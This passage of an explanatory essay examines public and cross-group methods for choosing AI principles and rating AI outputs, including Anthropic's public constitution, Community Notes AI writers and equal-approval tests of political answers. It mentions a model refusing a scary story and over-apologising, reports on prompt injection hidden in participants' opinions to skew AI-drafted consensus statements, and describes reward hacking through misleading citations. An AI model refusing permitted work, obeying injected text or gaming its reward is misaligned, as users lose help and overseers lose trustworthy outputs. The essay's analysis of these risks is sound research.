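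Merging produced principles whose wording nobody had voted on. For example, three separate statements about racism, sexism and discrimination became one principle. The researchers merged statements partly so that an idea would not gain extra weight in training just because several people had submitted it. But the result depends on what they counted as the same idea. They kept a principle asking for the response that is "as truthful as possible" separate from one asking for a response "as reliable, honest, and close to the truth as possible". Anthropic acknowledges that keeping the duplicates might have represented majority opinion better, and that it is unsure whether it struck the right balance.

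Rewording can change a principle even when it keeps most of the words. Two responses might both satisfy "AI should be respectful", but under "Choose the response that is most respectful", the grader model should always prefer the more respectful one. Another principle favours the response that is "least scary". Participants who wanted an AI that isn't frightening presumably didn't object to it writing scary stories. But when the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one.

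Some of the most powerful choices came later still, during training. Early versions of both models answered "hey" with an apology for their previous inappropriate responses, because training rewarded harmlessness too heavily. Anthropic corrected this by reducing the weight of the harmlessness data. No participant had voted on this change, which affected every conversation. The choice of training prompts also mattered, because a principle that wins the vote can still have almost no effect if training never uses it. Anthropic used the same prompts for both models and later concluded that this was probably a mistake, as some public principles had little bearing on those prompts.

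### The charge of majority rule

Caputo, a legal scholar who compares the training of AI models with theories of how judges should decide cases, describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". The chosen principles apply to all the model's conversations, including those with people who reject them. He writes that the majority won on divisive statements such as those in the Polis report, where the groups disagreed on whether AI should prioritise marginalised communities and whether it should put the common good above individual preferences.

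His examples do not support this. Huang and colleagues excluded both the statement about the common good and its opposite, which put individual liberty first, for lack of agreement across the groups. The statement about marginalised communities is not among the 75 principles either. More people may have agreed than disagreed with these statements, but that was not enough for inclusion under group-informed consensus.

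The criticism is stronger where the score offers no protection. A principle can pass even if 15% of each group withhold their agreement, or 27% of one group if the other is unanimous. The score also doesn't protect minorities that Polis does not place in a group of their own. If a religious minority made up 5% of each group and unanimously opposed a principle that 92% of everyone else accepted, the principle would still pass, with a score of 0.76. A group's power to block a principle also doesn't help it get its own vital concerns onto the list.

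Caputo suggests that people might instead set the values of the AI they use. This would avoid imposing one list on everyone, but it can't settle rules that protect other people, such as whether a model should help with fraud. He also favours guiding models with a collection of decided cases, as in work by a University of Washington team with which he now collaborates. People who cannot agree on a principle may still agree on what an AI should do in a particular case. An organiser could try to influence those judgements too, but would find it harder to disguise this with vague wording.

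### Later attempts

In the nearest parallel to the Anthropic experiment, Konya, Schirch and colleagues used Remesh in 2023 to ask Americans to help write guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Bridging-based ranking identified points of agreement, and a language model turned them into policy clauses. Experts and members of the public then revised the text before a final vote. That vote let people reject a clause if the drafting had distorted what they meant, a check the Anthropic process lacked. It doesn't prevent infiltration, since fake participants could vote in the final round too.

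CIP has since built an open-source tool that lets any group write a constitution on Polis and select principles by group-informed consensus. CIP's *Community Models* describes the tool's use by Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers and people re-entering society after long prison sentences. The tool has an existing model draft an answer, check the draft against the constitution and revise it, without retraining the model.

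All three communities completed a constitution, and some of the results were quite specific. The former prisoners wanted the AI to recommend contacting a lawyer before a parole officer, because standard advice can get people on parole into trouble. An outside panel of experts might have missed this. But members made little use of the chatbots, partly because anyone can already tell an ordinary chatbot what they want. CIP concludes that collective rules matter more for systems whose users can't adjust them, such as a hospital's triage system or a school district's AI tutor. Outsiders would also have more reason to manipulate the vote for those systems.

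Some later methods choose principles without looking for agreement across groups. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reduced 495 items, including statements from the Anthropic experiment, to 185 principles. They measured how often each principle led a language model to choose the same responses as people had chosen in existing datasets. They also cut Anthropic's 58 principles to 15, using a statistical method that groups related principles and removes redundant ones. A model trained on the shorter list did well on safety tests without losing its reasoning ability. This approach is useful for finding principles that work in training, but a principle can match the average person's choices and still be unacceptable to a large minority.

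They also found that positively framed principles, such as choosing the "most reliable" response, matched human preferences better than negative ones, such as choosing the "least unreliable", but that the trained models followed negative principles better. Whoever controls the wording may therefore change how well the model obeys a principle by turning "The AI should not do X" into a positive instruction, even if every voter would regard the two versions as equivalent.

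OpenAI has consulted the public on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranking four responses to each and explaining their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Where the rankings differed, researchers and AI models drafted changes to the document.

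OpenAI looked for preferences that participants shared, but does not describe using a bridging score. Its internal reviewers decided which changes to adopt, defer or reject, and it did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. Because the company made the final decision, fake participants could influence the drafts but not approve them. This makes the process hard to brigade, but also gives the public little control.

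*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same participants, selected criteria by average rating rather than by a bridging score. People rated criteria for a good response from −10 to 10, and for each prompt the researchers kept up to four compatible criteria with the highest averages. This method can favor a divisive criterion that a bridging score would penalize. If 70% of people rate a criterion 8 and the other 30% rate it −4, its average is 4.4, which is higher than that of a criterion everyone rates 4. The researchers acknowledge that their short lists often reflect the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants, and they also released the full, conflicting set of criteria.

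No developer is known to have used a bridging score to choose its current constitution, or to have announced a plan in 2026 to do so. Anthropic used the public constitution to train a research model, but when it published the results in 2023, Claude still relied on the principles its employees had written. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as an evolving document and its public consultations as one source of feedback.

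## Training and judging AI behaviour by cross-group approval

When voters choose principles, a model still has to interpret them. Developers can skip that step by having people rate the model's answers and calculating a bridging score from the ratings. They can use the score to test a finished model or to reward a model during training, so that it learns to give answers that opposing groups both approve of.

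### Rewarding a writer for support from both sides

The usual way to train a model on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It resembles Anthropic's training on a constitution, except that people, rather than a grader model, choose between the responses. A reward model learns to predict their choices and guides the training. It tends to favour whatever most raters like.

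*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed a variant called reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). Its reward model would predict how raters with different viewpoints would each rate a draft note. The system would combine these predictions into an expected note intercept and use that as the reward. AI systems could write notes alongside people, but only people would decide which notes appear.

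Suppose 70% of raters are at −0.5 and 30% at +0.5, the global average is 0.17, and the reward model predicts these average ratings for two drafts:

| Draft | Raters at −0.5 | Raters at +0.5 | Average over all raters | Expected intercept, without penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

A reward based on the overall average would favour draft A, while RLCF would favour B.

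Three of the paper's nine authors work on Community Notes at X. The paper sets out a research agenda and contains no training results. It warns that a writer trained only to maximise the predicted score would settle on bland, inoffensive wording, and suggests also rewarding notes that try a new style or line of research. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) has since also used the name RLCF, for a reward based on scientific citations.

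### How AI-written notes do with real raters

X has let AI systems propose notes since September 2025. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer there for three months. They used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts. Their writer relied on existing models and was not trained on ratings, so the results don't measure what RLCF would add.

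On the scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters both scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Li and Bakker describe the AI notes as better received across the political spectrum, but the advantage was very small on the right, and a bridging rule needs support from both sides.

Only 13.1% of the AI notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. Timing explains at least part of this. The AI writer could propose a note only after enough users had flagged the post, so its notes usually came later and received fewer ratings (a median of 22, against 51 for human notes). When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. The difference in the share of notes reaching "helpful" was then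 not statistically significant.

Raters praised the sources in AI notes more often than those in human notes, and they less often called AI notes biased or argumentative. Raters who found fault called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often, but they were more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed (37% against 26%). The AI sometimes corrected jokes and opinions as if they were factual claims.

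X's own system, the Community Writer, comes closer to RLCF. It uses the general-purpose model Grok 4.20 and CN Grok, a version trained further on Community Notes data to write notes that people will find helpful. The Community Notes team describes the system in Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. During four weeks in June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that reached "helpful" status, while using 22% of contributors' ratings.

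Much of this efficiency may come from filtering. In the largest feed of posts, the system drafted notes for 76,787 posts but submitted them for only 8,981, and 946 of those posts got a "helpful" note from it. It also deletes notes that get poor early ratings, so they stop using up ratings. The evaluation doesn't compare CN Grok's notes with Grok 4.20's, so it doesn't show how much the training on community feedback helped.

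Among posts with a "helpful" note, 42% had no proposal from a human. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that contributors saw the AI note and felt no need for an alternative. Some of these posts might never have attracted a human writer, while others might have attracted one if AI notes had not discouraged volunteers, a risk Li and colleagues had raised.

### Revising a note from raters' comments

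Raters can also improve an AI's draft without retraining the model. In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok may then write a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions up to early May, covering 10,600 posts.

Final versions scored higher than first drafts, and notes with more revisions improved more. Some of this improvement may be due to chance, because the system is most likely to replace poorly rated notes. A draft that happened to get harsh raters would tend to score better next time even if the new wording were no better.

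Grok adopted 38% of suggestions that criticised a source but about 1% of those that expressed a value judgement. Suggestions from raters with extreme positions led to smaller improvements. The model therefore has considerable power over which objections affect the result, although raters can still reject it.

Despite the revisions, only 1.8% of collaborative notes became "helpful", compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. A shortage of raters is a likely cause. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, while a note effectively needs ten ratings to become "helpful". Only 41% of those who rated a first version also rated the second. The collaborative notes still extended coverage somewhat, since about three-quarters of the posts they addressed had no other proposed note.

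### Protecting raters from a flood of notes

AI can write notes much faster than volunteers can rate them. X therefore gives each AI writer a daily limit that depends on its hit rate over the previous two weeks:

hit rate = (helpful notes − not helpful notes) / all notes

The hit-rate calculation leaves out notes that have fewer than ten ratings and no status. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. An organiser can't simply flood the system through one account, because unsuccessful notes reduce the number that account can submit.

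The limit also makes blocking more powerful. Suppose an AI writer has 1,000 notes that count, 220 of them helpful and 20 not helpful, which gives a hit rate of 20%. If a hostile group keeps 100 of the helpful notes at "needs more ratings", the rate drops to 10% and the writer's limit falls from 500 notes a day to 50. X has extra rules for sudden drops in quality, which could change the exact figures.

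The Community Writer's deletion system could be easier to exploit. It can delete a note after three or four ratings if it predicts with very high confidence that the note will fail, and the required confidence is lower from five ratings onwards. A few early votes could therefore remove a note before most contributors have seen it. The system accounts for which side the ratings came from, but the evaluation doesn't test it against coordinated raters.

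Hostile ratings could also affect notes that the AI hasn't written yet. Before submitting a note, the Community Writer compares it with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures, and rejects it if it repeats a specific pattern in the failures. If organised raters repeatedly block notes making the same correction, the AI may learn to stop proposing it. Training the AI on those ratings could make the effect last longer. Li and colleagues call for better checks that raters are distinct people, but these checks may not stop political supporters from suppressing notes, because each supporter may be a distinct person.

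### Maximum equal approval for political answers

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2025), Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a bridging standard for chatbots' answers to political questions. Under this standard, which he calls maximum equal approval, as many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve.

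*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines maximum equal approval. For a prompt x and a response y, let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the two sides' approval scores. A response is on the Pareto frontier if no other response raises one side's score without lowering the other's. Maximum equal approval picks the response on that frontier with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|. Without the frontier requirement, an answer that both sides dislike equally would count as perfectly neutral.

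To test the idea, the researchers adapted 200 questions on 20 divisive American policy issues from Reddit posts. Five models answered the questions normally, and GPT also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer with a paragraph from each side. The 7,434 American participants stated their own positions and rated four answers each, without knowing which model had written them. Ratings measure how strongly participants agreed that they approved of an answer, from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree"), with 0.5 as neutral and 0.75 as "agree".

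| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Share of issues where it came closest to maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, normal | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, normal | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, normal | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok, normal | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, normal | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

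The balanced answers did well, and people approved of them only slightly less than they approved of answers that took their own side. Both sides liked Grok's normal answers almost equally, but there was usually another answer that both sides liked more. Every issue had an answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. Stray and colleagues call this high approval, though 0.60 is closer to neutral than to "agree".

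Some people objected to hearing the other side at all. On abortion, the balanced answer scored 26 points lower among conservatives than the conservative answer. But when the researchers asked whether an answer was fair, which is closer to Stray's original definition, balanced answers scored at most two points lower on average. People may therefore accept an answer as fair even when they would prefer one that agrees with them.

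A separate Stanford study had similar results. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning bias in popular models, and many models could take a more neutral stance that more users trusted (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*).

### Objections to equal approval

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that developers can only approximate neutrality. Maximum equal approval is also an approximation, because someone must choose the issues, the sides and the question that separates them. Stray and colleagues divide people separately on each issue instead of by party, which helps because many participants held a mix of liberal and conservative positions. The method can handle more than two sides, but the test used two.

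Equal approval is harder to defend when one side is wrong about the facts. *The AI changed my mind. Should it?* discusses whether an AI should present all views as equally valid when someone asks if the war in Gaza is a genocide. A model could give a definite answer based on the law and evidence, stress the complexity, or set out arguments from both sides. Stray and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by choosing issues that depend mainly on values. They expect that having to satisfy opponents will encourage accuracy, but they didn't test this on factual disputes.

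The rule can also give up a lot of approval for a little equality. Suppose only two answers are available. The first scores 0.65 on both sides, and the second scores 0.64 on one side and 0.80 on the other. Both are on the frontier, and the rule picks the first. Choosing the second would lower one side's approval by one point and raise the other's by fifteen. Polis's product would rank the second answer higher, while Remesh's minimum would rank the first higher.

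People can manipulate equal approval without fake accounts by exaggerating their dislike of a balanced answer. Suppose a balanced answer scores 0.68 with conservatives and 0.69 with liberals, while a more conservative one scores 0.74 and 0.60. With honest ratings, the balanced answer wins because the gap between its scores is 0.01, compared with 0.14 for the other. If a fifth of conservatives, who would otherwise have given the balanced answer an average rating, give it 0 instead, its conservative score falls to about 0.54. Its gap grows to about 0.15, so the more conservative answer wins.

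Maximum equal approval is so far a way of testing answers. The 2026 study didn't train a model to maximise it.

### Consensus statements drafted by AI

A group can ask a model to write one statement that everybody can accept, instead of rating separate answers. The best-known example is the Habermas machine, which researchers tested in Britain in a study published in 2024. Participants criticised its first drafts before choosing a final version. *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño, Contet and colleagues, 2025) reports that people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated the AI's statements as better at reflecting minority views. Later projects, including the Remesh dialogues with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, applied similar methods to larger groups.

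In a Polis vote, a participant's text is used only for others to vote on. When a model drafts the consensus, it takes that text as input, so a participant can hide instructions in an opinion to make the model favour one view or ignore others, an attack called prompt injection. Gudiño and colleagues found that three small, widely available models were broadly vulnerable to it. Texts that sounded rational or gave instructions were especially effective, and successful attacks tended to favour the positions of economically and socially conservative parties.

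Combining filtering, more structured handling of opinions and extra training reduced successful attacks to almost zero when the group's result was clear. However, attackers can adapt to known filters, and the figure leaves out ambiguous results, where a small amount of manipulation might matter most. The models tested were also much smaller than the one behind the original Habermas machine, so their failure rates may not apply to it.

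A final cross-group vote, like the one in the Remesh dialogues, adds protection but works less well against subtle changes. If an injected instruction makes the model omit one group's main concern, the remaining text may still be acceptable to everyone. The statement would then get a high bridging score, and voters might not notice the omission unless they could compare the statement with the original opinions.

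### Optimising against predicted approval

Asking people to rate every draft is expensive, so developers often use a model to predict their ratings. This works reasonably well for sorting ordinary drafts, but less well when a system searches for the draft with the highest predicted rating, because that search also finds the drafts whose ratings the model overestimates most.

Suppose a writer produces 100 notes that would all have a true intercept of 0.30, and the predictions are typically off by 0.05. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest prediction will average about 0.43. That is above the 0.40 threshold, although every note would actually fall 0.10 short. Supernotes had a similar gap between simulated and real scores.

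Training can make the problem worse, because the language model may learn to produce features that mislead the reward model. For example, if the reward model scores notes with official-looking sources too highly, the language model may cite more of them whether or not they support its claims. Li and colleagues call the risk of persuasive but inaccurate notes "helpfulness hacking". They suggest giving raters AI tools that argue for and against a note, so that people can check its evidence instead of relying on its tone.

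Using language models to predict public opinion on policy is also risky. The MIT thesis *Beyond Majority* used them to simulate how different groups would respond to rewritten policy proposals. The selected rewrite raised simulated agreement, but the simulation matched real responses poorly even before the rewriting. The thesis therefore treats the result as a way to screen ideas rather than as a forecast. Stray and colleagues propose simulated survey respondents as a cheaper way to test new answers, and say developers should validate the simulations against real responses. Developers would need to repeat those checks with new participants after training a model on the simulated scores.

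On Community Notes, human raters still decide whether a note appears, so a wrong prediction of their approval mostly wastes their time. If a developer trained a chatbot on predicted approval and released it without a similar check, the errors would reach users directly.

### A proved limit on a group's gain

None of these bridging methods has a general limit on what a group can gain by misreporting. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a different method that does, called population-proportional alignment. It uses people's choices between pairs of responses to assign each response a probability. If 51% of evaluators prefer one of two answers, standard RLHF without added constraints learns to give that answer every time, whereas a perfectly proportional model would give it 51% of the time.

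The method has two central guarantees. Let wₖ be the share of people whose favourite response is k, and π(k) the probability that the model gives it. Proportionality requires

π(k) ≥ α × wₖ

where α is above 0 and at most 1, and can vary with the population's preferences. A higher α means closer proportionality. If one group misreports its preferences to promote its favourite, the other guarantee limits the result to

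π(k) ≤ γ₁ × wₖ + (1 − γ₁)

with γ₁ above 0 and at most 1. If γ₁ is 1, a group with 20% of the population can never get its favourite more than 20% of the time. If γ₁ is 0.5, the limit is 60%, which is much less reassuring. The rule isn't strategyproof, because an individual may still gain by lying, but it restricts how over-represented a group can become.

Meeting the strongest version of both guarantees would mean picking a person at random and using that person's favourite. Pairwise choices don't contain enough information to do this exactly, since different populations can produce the same totals. Kim and colleagues instead estimate which population shares are possible and build a policy from them. They prove that this policy satisfies weaker forms of both guarantees.

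Proportionality differs most clearly from bridging when fake accounts pose as members of the other side. In the earlier Polis example, 20 infiltrators raised statement P's product from 0 to 0.37, enough to beat Q. Suppose the 65 people who approved P also preferred it to everything else. Under perfect proportionality, P would start with a probability of 65%, and 20 more accounts backing it would raise that to 85 out of 120, or 71%, whichever side they pretended to be on. Fake accounts would still count, however, so an organiser with enough of them would win most of the probability.

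Bridging can find a compromise that proportionality misses. Suppose half of a population most wants answer X, the other half most wants Y, and everybody would accept Z as a second choice. A perfectly proportional model would give X and Y half the time each and never give Z, because its output depends only on people's favourites. A bridging rule would choose Z. Proportionality also gives weight to favourites that most people find unacceptable. If 5% of people most wanted an answer that insulted a minority, a perfectly proportional model would give that answer 5% of the time. Under bridging, opposition from other groups would keep the answer's score low.

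Proportionality is therefore better suited to choices where variety is harmless and each group should have its turn, such as recommending films. A note beneath a post has to serve all its readers at once, and choosing at random between two partisan notes would give half of them a note they reject.
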